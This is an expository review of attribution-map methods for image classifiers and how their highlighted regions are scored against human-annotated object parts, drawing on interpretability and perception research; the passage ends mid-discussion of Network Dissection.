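# Attribution maps and the object parts people recognise

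## What is an attributed region, and what is an object part?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each answer it has learned to give, such as "cardinal" or "goldfinch". An attribution map assigns every pixel a number for its contribution to one of these scores, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers use these maps to find out, for instance, whether a network tells birds apart by their plumage or by the branches behind them.

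Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained networks to score named properties of birds in photographs, including "wing pattern", and then drew an attribution map for that score. The map covered the entire bird, whereas a person asked to point at the wing pattern would point at the wing.

When an attribution map shows heat outside a bird's wing, the network may be using the whole bird to judge the wing, or the method used to draw the map may have spread the heat. Telling whether heat falls outside the wing also requires deciding where the wing ends, which is harder than it sounds.

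### Four ways to make a map

The simplest recipe uses the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight tells you how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S_c$ for class $c$:

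$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $w$. The map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the picture has red, green and blue channels. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

The gradient is a slightly odd measure of contribution, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example of how it fails. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ goes from 0 to 1, so $x$ made the difference. But $f$ is flat from $x=1$ onwards, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. For the same reason, a wing might get no heat if it is already so red that more red would not raise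 the score.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the picture $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the small example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in $f$. This holds in general: the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The price is the baseline. A pixel that is already black in the photograph has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and gets no credit however much the network depends on it, which is awkward for a crow. (Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing maps.)

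Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural path, because it gives the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) recounts counterexamples that other researchers later found to the original uniqueness claims, and offers repaired sets of axioms. Even with these repairs, there is more than one reasonable way to assign credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, averages over every order in which the inputs could change and splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

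Grad-CAM starts from inside the network. A convolutional network builds up feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly some learned pattern responds at each place in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that this layer combines high-level content with some remaining sense of place. They weight each map by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ grid positions, then add the maps up and drop the negative values:

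$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse. For VGG, a standard classifier of the time, the grid is 14 by 14, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A small bird's beak can fit in one or two cells. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, and this stretching produces the smooth edges of the Grad-CAM blob, which do not trace the edge of anything in the picture.

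Occlusion uses no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $I_p$ is the image with the square at position $p$, the map is simply

$$M_c(p) = S_c(I) - S_c(I_p)$$

When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. This is the most direct of the four methods, since it changes the picture and measures the effect. It is also slow, because the network has to run once for every position of the square, and the square's size limits how fine the map can be. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with a tiny fraction of the computation. Grey squares also do not occur in nature,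 and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that altering pixels may lower the score merely because the network was not trained on such pictures. One response, described in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), is to fill the square with random pixels instead.

An attributed region is the part of the map above a threshold, which researchers choose in different ways. To draw boxes round objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and took the largest connected piece. Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and used a colour-based segmentation program to fill in the rest, because the gradient might mark only its most distinctive part. Depending on the threshold, the same heatmap of a bird could give a region the size of its head or of the whole bird.

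### Which output the map explains

Every method above starts with a choice of output, which can be something other than a class. Grad-CAM works for any quantity that has a gradient, whether inside the network or at its end, including a word in a generated caption.

The "wing pattern" map explains concept scores. It comes from a concept bottleneck model, a classifier $f(g(x))$ in which $g$ scores named concepts in the image $x$ and $f$ predicts the class from those scores. Margeloiu and colleagues drew their bird heatmaps from $g$ alone. The model scores solid, spotted and striped wings separately, and each score has its own map, so they averaged these maps to make the "wing pattern" heatmap.

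Whether an attributed region is a mistake depends on which output the map explains. For the same photograph and model, high attribution on the beak is misplaced in a map for "wing pattern" but may be correct in a map for "cardinal".

Researchers also map single internal units, meaning individual feature maps inside the network, and the resulting regions can differ considerably from those for the class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the class score fell most when the grey square covered a wheel. In another photograph, the most active map responded to people's faces, while the class score depended on a dog. The class score draws on many feature maps, so the most active one is a poor guide to what the score depends on.

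Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, get a region for a unit more simply. They collect the unit's activations over a whole dataset and find the level that only the top 0.5% exceed. Then they enlarge the unit's map for each image to the image's size and keep the pixels that reach that level. These pixels show where the unit is active, but finding which pixels made it active requires the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first filters cover 7 by 7 pixels. The next step takes the maximum over 3 by 3 neighbouring filter positions, spaced two pixels apart, so each feature then depends on 11 by 11 pixels. After five such layers, the receptive field covers a large share of the image. A strong response at the grid cell over the wing may therefore depend partly on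 the head.

### What people treat as a part

Psychologists were debating where parts begin and end long before there were heatmaps. Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*, started from a geometric principle called transversality: when two solid shapes push into each other at random, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease, like the one around the base of a candle stuck in a cake. A visual system that divides things at concave creases will therefore tend to recover the pieces, whether or not they were ever separate. For smooth surfaces, which have no sharp crease, Hoffman and Richards put the cut where the surface bends inward most strongly. They call this the minima rule because the cut follows the negative minima of the surface's curvature.

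Their best evidence comes from drawings that can be seen in two ways. In the Schröder staircase, the viewer sees a flight of steps from above, then suddenly from below. When the view switches, every concave edge becomes convex and every convex edge becomes concave, so the rule predicts new part boundaries. As predicted, two dots that appeared to be on one step now appear to be on two different steps, even though the drawing hasn't changed.

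The minima rule does not always determine a single cut, though. An L-shaped block has only one crease, on the inside of the bend, and people can see at least three reasonable ways of continuing the cut from there. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman object that, for outlines in general, the rule gives the points where cuts should start and finish but does not pair them up, so it does not yet define the parts. They propose that, other things being equal, people prefer the shortest cut. Hoffman and Singh (1997), in *Salience of visual parts*, add that some parts stand out more than others, depending on their size relative to the object, how far they protrude and how strong their boundary is.

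The bird's beak and legs stick out and meet the body at clear creases. A folded wing lies flat against the flank, and much of its border is a change in the feathers with hardly any crease. Geometry therefore helps least with parts like the wing, which is the part in our example.

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, based a theory of recognition on such cuts. In this theory, the visual system extracts edges, divides the object at deep concavities, and matches each piece to one of about 36 simple volumes, which he named geons, such as blocks, cylinders, cones and wedges. It then compares the arrangement of the pieces with memory. The same geons can form different objects when arranged differently. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and on top it makes a pail. Colour and texture have only a secondary role in this initial recognition.

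Not everyone accepts that people recognise objects by their parts. The main rival theory holds that memory stores views of whole objects. According to Biederman (2001), the dispute centres on how people recognise an object when it is rotated in depth. The answer may not matter much for judging heatmaps, because people can name a wing and point to it even if they did not need it to recognise the bird.

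The attributes people name depend on how specific the category is. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, took lists of attributes that people had written for categories at three levels: general (furniture), everyday (table) and specific (kitchen table). Psychologists call the middle level basic because people name it first and most readily. Tversky and Hemenway counted an attribute as a part if it fitted "has a", so a saw's teeth counted but "cuts" did not. After judges corrected the lists for consistency, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the specific level. In the raw lists, the figures were 38%, 66% and 58%, a smaller rise from the general to the basic level.

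Murphy (1991) separates two readings of this result. Parts might make the basic level special, or basic categories might be special because they are informative and distinct from one another, with shared parts as a side effect.

Tversky and Hemenway also found that things from different basic categories differ in their parts, while the specific kinds within one category share their parts and differ in other ways. A bird has a beak and a chair does not, but a cardinal and a goldfinch both have beaks and wings and differ mostly in colour, marking and shape. On either reading, this finding matters for bird photographs, because detecting a wing does not help a network sort birds by species. What is on the wing does help, but the task gives the network no information about where the wing ends.

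### How datasets turn parts into labels

Comparing heatmaps with parts across thousands of pictures requires labels, which come in three main forms. A box is a rectangle round the object, a keypoint is one point on a part, and a mask marks every pixel of that part.

CUB-200-2011, the source of the running example, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird and a keypoint on each visible part. It also has labels for attributes such as wing colour. Margeloiu and colleagues used 112 of these attributes as concepts and, following earlier work, gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. This simplification introduces errors. A keypoint marks where the wing is but not how far it extends. A heatmap over the whole bird will always cover the wing's keypoint, so the score must be chosen with this in mind.

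PASCAL-Part marks object parts with masks. It has 193 kinds of part for 20 kinds of object, across about 19,000 images, according to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its labels can be as specific as "left front cat leg". When Zhou and colleagues merged it with other datasets, they dropped "left" and "front", and a pixel on that leg was labelled cat, leg and black. All three labels are correct, so heat on that pixel cannot show by itself which of them the network responded to.

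Li and colleagues designed PartImageNet++ to cover all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, with 100 images per category and 406,364 masks in total. What counted as a part depended on choices they made along the way. They looked up each category's parts in Wikidata, an open database, and where the answer was unclear, they asked volunteers which parts mattered to them for recognising the object. They aimed for three to eight parts per category, and the parts had to make up the whole object.

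These rules remove some parts and change others. Where two parts overlap heavily, only the larger one stays, so an acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no strings. Some overlaps are allowed. A ram's horn, for example, has its own mask and also counts as part of the head. A maraca has only a head and a stick, which is too few parts, so the stick is split into a joint and a handle. A flatworm has no parts that anyone could agree on, so the annotators marked the whole worm as one part.

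The design mostly hides disagreement between people. One annotator marked all 100 images of a category, which keeps the outlines consistent but leaves no second set to compare them with. Inspectors looked at ten images per category and sent the whole category back if two of them broke the rules. This checks whether the annotator followed the rules, not whether another person would have drawn the same outline for a wing.

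The disagreement can be seen indirectly by comparing the new dataset with an older one, PartImageNet, which had already labelled 158 of the same categories. Li and colleagues reused the labels for 90 and had the other 68 relabelled because they found the old divisions too coarse and some part names inaccurate. PartImageNet had divided most four-legged animals into head, body, foot and tail. Two careful teams therefore divided 68 kinds of object into parts differently. A heatmap that lit up only a ram's horns would match a labelled part in the new dataset, but would cover only some of the labelled head in a dataset that doesn't divide the head further.

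### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or have marked, and faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the network's output depends on. A wing mask can only measure plausibility, because it records where a person saw a wing and is made without using the network.

A map can be plausible without being faithful, as an example from Selvaraju and colleagues shows. They applied guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that changes how the signal passes back through the ReLUs, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" is sharp and includes the cat's stripes, ears and eyes, so the cat's half looks plausible on its own. But the map for "boxer", the dog, is nearly identical. The network's two scores do not depend on the same pixels, since sliding a grey square over the picture gives a different map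 for each animal. A map that hardly changes between the two classes therefore cannot be tracking what either score depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues describe this fault as a failure to discriminate between classes.

The opposite case is harder to establish. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients marked pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. A person marking the evidence would leave out the leaf. But butterflies of this kind sit on leaves, so the leaf may well have raised the model's score. If it did, the map is faithful even though it looks wrong.

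The bird could be another such case. Its map is implausible because it highlights the tail for a wing pattern. Margeloiu and colleagues took maps like this as a sign that the model's concepts correspond to nothing meaningful in the image, but they also allowed that existing attribution methods may be ill-suited to concept bottleneck models. A heatmap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because of a more general form of this problem. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between the side effects of altering a picture, a fault in the network and a fault in the attribution method.

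## How is the match between a region and a part measured?

Researchers use scores to compare maps with parts across thousands of pictures. Most scores compare the map with a mask, box or keypoint that a person marked, so they measure plausibility. In a smaller group of tests, researchers alter the picture and record how the network's output changes, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

### Four scores and one small bird

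Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which depends only on the hottest pixel of a map. If that pixel lies on the annotated object, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The map does not have to cover the whole object, and it needs almost no processing first.

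Intersection over union (IoU) compares the attributed region $R$ with the mask $M$. It divides the pixels they share by the pixels that belong to at least one of them, so it reaches 1 only when the two are identical. Recall is more forgiving, since it is just the share of the part that the region covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R \cup M|}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|M|}$$

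A third score needs no threshold. It adds up the attribution $A_i$ inside the mask and divides by the total:

$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

This score goes by several names, including relevance mass accuracy and the energy-based pointing game. It assumes that no attribution is negative, so researchers have to handle any negative values first. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) warns that squaring the values, a common choice, counts evidence against the class as evidence for it.

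The last score is for datasets that have keypoints instead of masks. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) is the share of images in which a predicted point $p_n$, such as the hottest pixel, lies close enough to the annotated point $k_n$:

$$\mathrm{PCK} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, \lVert p_n - k_n \rVert \le \alpha \max(h_n, w_n) \,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bird's box has height $h_n$ and width $w_n$, and $\alpha$ is a tolerance, often 0.1.

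Suppose a bird fills 40 pixels of a 10 by 10 pixel image, and its beak fills 4. The attributed region is a patch of 16 pixels on the head that includes the whole beak. The heat is even across the patch, except that one beak pixel is slightly hotter. The table compares this map with two uninformative maps. One spreads its heat evenly over the bird and the other over the whole image, and each has its peak at a random pixel.

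| Score | Heat on the head | Heat over the bird | Heat over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, beak | 1 | 0.10 on average | 0.04 on average |
| Recall, beak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IoU, beak | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mass in the beak | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mass on the bird | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

The same map scores perfectly or poorly depending on the row. Recall is useless on its own, because a map that covers everything has perfect recall. A mass of 0.25 in the beak is well above chance, but it is exactly the beak's share of the patch (4 of 16 pixels). The map picks out the head, with almost no preference for the beak within it. Its pointing game score is 1 only because one pixel in the beak is slightly hotter than the rest.

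PCK is sensitive to $\alpha$ at this scale. Suppose the bird's box is 8 by 8 pixels, the beak is a 2 by 2 square and the keypoint is on one of the beak's pixels. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the tolerance is 0.8 pixels, so a peak on any of the other three beak pixels is a miss. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the tolerance is 1.6 pixels, so a peak anywhere on the beak counts as a hit, as does a peak on some of the pixels beside it.

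These scores also cover one part at a time, so they don't measure whether a network's regions differ from one another. A network that produced the same whole-bird map for "beak", "wing" and "tail" would have perfect recall on all three.

### Thresholds, small parts and chance

Real maps have graded values, so the IoU depends on the threshold. Suppose the beak pixels in the example have a value of 1, the other 12 pixels of the patch 0.6 and the rest of the bird 0.2. A cut at 15% of the maximum, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for their boxes, keeps the entire bird and gives an IoU with the beak of 0.10. A cut at 50% keeps only the patch and gives 0.25, and a cut at 70% keeps only the beak and gives 1. The mass in the beak is 0.25 whichever cut is used.

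One way around this is to keep only the N hottest pixels, where N is the number of pixels in the mask. *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports relevance rank accuracy, the share of these pixels that fall inside the annotation. The graded map scores 1 on this measure, although three quarters of its heat lies outside the beak. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) chose their threshold for IoU in the same way, but the score hid substantial attribution on other objects, so they added a mass score.

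Small parts have a further disadvantage when the map's grid is coarse. When a region contains the whole part, the IoU is the part's area divided by the region's area. One Grad-CAM cell on the VGG network covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a one-cell region containing an 8-by-8-pixel beak cannot score above 0.25, even if the network used only the beak. Kim and colleagues describe an IoU of 0.5 as a lenient pass mark for their simple synthetic images, but hardly any beak could reach it on this grid.

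The pointing game can also count a peak outside the part as a hit. The version in *There and Back Again* (2020) accepts a peak within 15 pixels of the annotation. For a beak 16 pixels square, that margin makes the area that counts as a hit more than seven times as large as the beak. Keypoints raise a similar problem. According to *Tell me why* (2025), evaluations on the CUB birds often put a box of fixed size around each keypoint and treat the box as the part.

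When the target is a whole object, a random guess can score well. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The box around the object covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random pixel would hit the box in the pointing game more often than not. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the pointing game on three of the networks. On those same networks, the share of its heat inside the object's exact outline was between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.18 for an even map.

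The choice between peak and mass can reverse a ranking. *READ* (2026) compares two attribution methods on annotated video and finds that, for all three network sizes, one puts its peak inside the object's box more often, while the other puts more of its total heat there. Neither method localises better in general, so when a paper reports only one of these scores, the choice of score determines which method appears better.

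### Scoring one part at a time

A map that covers a bird's body and always misses its feet can do well on a score for the whole bird. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, score each part separately to expose such gaps. Their method, PQAH, cuts the map off at half its maximum and computes the recall of each part $p$. It then combines this with precision, the share of the region that lies on the object:

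$$\mathrm{PH}_p = \frac{2\,P\,r_p}{P + r_p}, \qquad r_p = \frac{|R \cap M_p|}{|M_p|}, \qquad P = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R|}$$

Here $M_p$ is the mask of the part and $M$ is the mask of the whole object. Tursun and colleagues compute precision against the whole object because a classifier produces one map for "bird" and none for "beak", so the hot pixels can't be assigned to parts.

In the small example, the patch on the head lies entirely on the bird, so $P$ is 1, and it covers the beak, so the beak scores 1. An eye inside the patch would also score 1. If precision counted only the beak's own pixels, the beak would score 0.4. PQAH is therefore good for finding parts that a map misses but of little use for deciding whether the map singles out one part.

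Scores for individual parts reveal differences that averages hide. Tursun and colleagues compared a network trained normally with versions trained on pictures with a square blanked out or replaced by a piece of another picture. The median part scores, averaged over categories, were almost the same, at 0.60 for normal training and 0.61 for the other two. But the individual scores showed that the altered training improved coverage of small parts such as bottle mouths, animal tails and car mirrors. Similarly, Grad-CAM beat RISE, a method that averages over thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture, by 0.61 to 0.52 overall, but RISE did best on aeroplanes.

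Their most practical example is a classifier of chest X-rays. They divided the lungs into six regions and found that the heat for COVID images was mostly on the left lung, while the heat for viral pneumonia was more often on the right. A single whole-lung score could not have shown this, because it counts heat on either side equally. Retraining with randomly erased patches reduced the imbalance, and accuracy rose from 94.97% to 96.03%.

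Tursun and colleagues accept that PQAH reflects a human perspective and that a high score doesn't make a network better at its task. Their remark that the stronger networks take more than half of the object into account is harder to defend, because the scores show where the heat is but not whether the network used those pixels.

### What people accept as a match

All of these formulas substitute for a person's judgement of whether a heatmap fits. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people make that judgement. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps of photographs in which a line marked the object's outline. A third of the participants saw each map as a plain mask, a third as contour lines and a third as a coloured heatmap. In each of 60 trials, the participant saw one map drawn with nine different settings, such as nine thresholds,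 and selected every version that captured the object.

The type of display made no significant difference by itself, but it affected how many more versions people accepted when the fit was better. For every 0.1 of extra IoU, people accepted about 0.8 more of the nine versions when they saw heatmaps or contours, but only about 0.4 more when they saw masks. Zhao and colleagues think people use the shading to discount the fainter areas, which they can't do with a mask. For one polar bear, a participant with heatmaps accepted six versions and a participant with masks accepted three.

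People also accepted maps that were too big more readily than maps that were too small. They accepted 3.59 versions on average when the map covered the object and spilled well beyond it, against 2.41 when it covered only a fraction of the object. IoU doesn't distinguish these cases, since a region four times too large and a region four times too small both score 0.25. The patch on the bird's head, measured against the beak, would count as too big by Zhao and colleagues' definition. People might well accept it, but that is a guess, because the study tested whole objects rather than parts such as beaks.

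How a map is drawn affects whether it looks right, even when the underlying numbers are identical. In the heatmaps, the setting that mattered most was the lowest value that still received a colour, which anyone preparing a figure can change with a slider.

### Removing parts from synthetic birds

To test whether a network depends on a beak, an experimenter would ideally remove the beak and change nothing else. Painting over the beak in a photograph, as researchers also do when testing concept models, has the same drawback as the grey square in occlusion, because the altered picture is unlike those the network was trained on.

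In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth avoided the problem by designing their own birds. They made 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, which can combine into 2,592 birds, and chose 50 of these combinations as species. A program attaches the parts to a neutral body and varies the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

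The training images include birds with missing parts. When the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as correct, with equal probability. Because the network has been trained on birds without beaks as well, a drop in its score after a beak is removed should come from the loss of the beak rather than from the image being unlike the training data.

Hesse and colleagues define a part's importance to the network as the drop in the class score when they remove it. To get the importance according to a map, they add up the attribution on the part. Their test of correctness, single deletion, compares the two rankings:

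$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

$\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two sets of importances for image $n$. A score of 1 means the map always ranks the parts correctly, and 0.5 means no relation on average.

Four other tests concern completeness. One checks whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species. Another keeps only the highlighted parts on the bird, which should leave the prediction unchanged, and a third removes them, which should change it. The last of these tests penalises maps that highlight parts or background objects whose removal barely affects the prediction, because otherwise a map of the whole bird would score very well. A sixth test, for contrast, checks whether the maps for two other species highlight the parts that each shares with the bird in the picture.

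BagNet had the best overall result among 24 combinations of network and explanation method. It is a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the results, which makes it easy to explain with a map. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network, but the ranking of methods changed from one network to another. All the methods were weak on correctness, as their maps tended to mark the important areas but rank them badly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a list of separate importance values may be too crude a description of what a network does.

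One of their results, for ProtoPNet, needs correcting. This classifier, which compares image patches with learned prototypes, scored only 0.24 for correctness, which would mean that its explanations ranked the parts roughly backwards. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) traced the score to an error in the published code and got 0.75 after fixing it. When they also replaced the boxes that stood for ProtoPNet's explanations with its more precise similarity maps, correctness rose to 0.83, but three of the four completeness scores fell. The boxes had been so large that they marked too many parts as important, which had raised their completeness scores. The network was the same in both cases, so these changes came only from how its explanations were drawn.

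Removing one part at a time can also understate a part's importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to identify a species, removing just one may not change its output, and both will appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes the network handles each part separately, which may not be true.

### When the score is low

Suppose a map for "cardinal" scores close to zero against a mask of the beak. The score alone does not show whether the map missed the network's use of the beak or correctly showed that the network uses the red feathers instead.

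Kim and colleagues illustrate this criticism with a baseball bat. People expect a network that recognises bats to look at the bat, but it may have learned that a hitter and a glove usually mean that a bat is present. A faithful map would then highlight the hitter and the glove and fail the test. This is a serious flaw in the test, because finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to draw attribution maps. High scores can also mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map can match the annotation perfectly while the network relies on something outside it. Matching the annotation is still commonly confused with fidelity, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity.

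To separate the two explanations, Kim and colleagues trained networks to follow known rules, so they knew which evidence each network should use. Each image contains a letter, a large box and a small box on a black background, and its label depends only on the objects the researchers chose. They confirmed that each network had learned the intended rule by testing it on new images with every combination of objects. When the rule involved a single object, most methods put more than half of their attribution on that object, on average. When the rule combined several objects, the averages mostly fell below half. In one image, integrated gradients gave the most attribution to the large box although the network used only the letter, so the error was in the map and not in the network.

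Nobody knows the rule an ordinary network follows. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends combining the pointing game with a test that alters the picture. If the map misses the mask but altering the highlighted pixels changes the output, the network has probably learned to use something people didn't expect.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three types of tumour in brain scans. Their standard network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in only 7% of cases, and the tumour contained 3% of the map's heat. Earlier research had shown that other features of the scan, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, can predict the tumour type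 in this dataset, so the network may have relied on those.

Akter and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests gave conflicting results for the pituitary maps. When they deleted the hottest pixels first, the probability of "pituitary" fell faster than that of either other tumour type, as it should if the map had found the real evidence. But when they started from a baseline image and restored the hottest pixels first, the pituitary maps did worst of the three. Perhaps almost any damage to the scan makes the network stop predicting "pituitary", in which case a poor map would pass the deletion test too. Akter and colleagues leave open whether the network used evidence outside the tumour.

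## Do networks trained only on class labels learn parts people can name?

A class label describes a whole picture, so a network trained only on these labels gets no information about where a wheel or a wing is. It may still develop a wheel detector if wheels help it to recognise cars. Early visualisations made this look common. When Zeiler and Fergus displayed the patches that activated individual filters most strongly, many showed recognisable parts.

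### Counting the parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, checked this impression by counting correct part detections in AlexNet. This network won the 2012 ImageNet contest and has 256 filters (the learned patterns behind the feature maps) in its last convolutional layer. They treated each peak in a filter's feature map as a detection of a certain part, such as a horse's ear, at that spot. A detection counted as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the part in PASCAL-Part.

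The researchers made it much easier for filters to match parts. The receptive field of a filter in the last layer covers most of the object, so they trained a regression for each filter and part to move and resize the field's box to fit the part. One filter may respond to only some of the ways a part can look, so a search program chose the best combination of filters for each part, about 19 on average. They looked only inside the known box around each object, and they used pictures from the network's training set.

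They measured average precision, which drops when a detector misses parts or responds to other things. They counted a part as having emerged if its best combination scored above 30%, a threshold they describe as generous, and 34 of 105 parts met it. The mean over all parts was 24.2% for combinations and 19.0% for the best single filters. Without the box adjustment, single filters averaged 6.1%.

Larger parts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score across all parts. A horse's torso scored 72.3% and its ear 6.6%. The main exceptions were small parts that help to identify the object, such as the bicycle wheel at 64.2%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also found that, ignoring false alarms, 71 of the 105 parts had a combination of filters that found at least half of their instances. Many filters therefore respond quite reliably to a part but also respond to many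 other things.

This AlexNet was not trained on class labels alone, because its last round of training was in object detection, using boxes around whole objects. The boxes seem to have made little difference, since a version trained only on ImageNet's class labels had a mean of 23.2%. A version trained to recognise scenes such as beaches had a mean of 18.1%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network learns parts to the degree that its task requires them. These numbers fit that conclusion, although the scene network was also trained on different pictures.

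### Why the best pictures mislead

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as car door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people what the filters respond to. For each filter and each of 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures with the strongest responses and decided whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, the annotators matched 7% of the filters to a part of the object, 3% to the background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. They found no common theme for 78%.

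The filters that matter most to the network are more likely to detect nameable parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues identified these filters by switching off one at a time and measuring how far the class score fell. Switching off the most influential filters together, about nine per class, lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8. The annotators had tied 40% of these influential filters to a part, so a selection of a network's most influential filters will show far more part detectors than a random sample would.

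The choice of pictures has a similar effect. When filters were judged only on the ten pictures that activated them most strongly, 59 of the annotated parts emerged, compared with 34 when every picture counted. Those ten pictures leave out a filter's weaker responses, which include most of its false alarms. They can also leave out how it responds to other objects. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so a figure showing only the cars would make it look like a wheel detector.

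If the patches that a filter responds to most strongly look coherent, that is only weak evidence that the filter stands for a part. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) recount in *Net2Vec* that earlier researchers mixed a layer's filters at random and found that the patches with the strongest responses to the mixtures looked coherent too.

### One filter or several?

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each filter over a whole dataset instead of using its ten best pictures. Their dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, of which 234 are parts and the rest are objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each filter, they took the regions where its response was in its top 0.5%, as Zhou and colleagues had done, and computed the IoU with each concept's masks. They summed the intersections and unions over all pictures with labels of the relevant type before dividing,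 so a "wing" filter scores lower if it responds in pictures without wings. A filter counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

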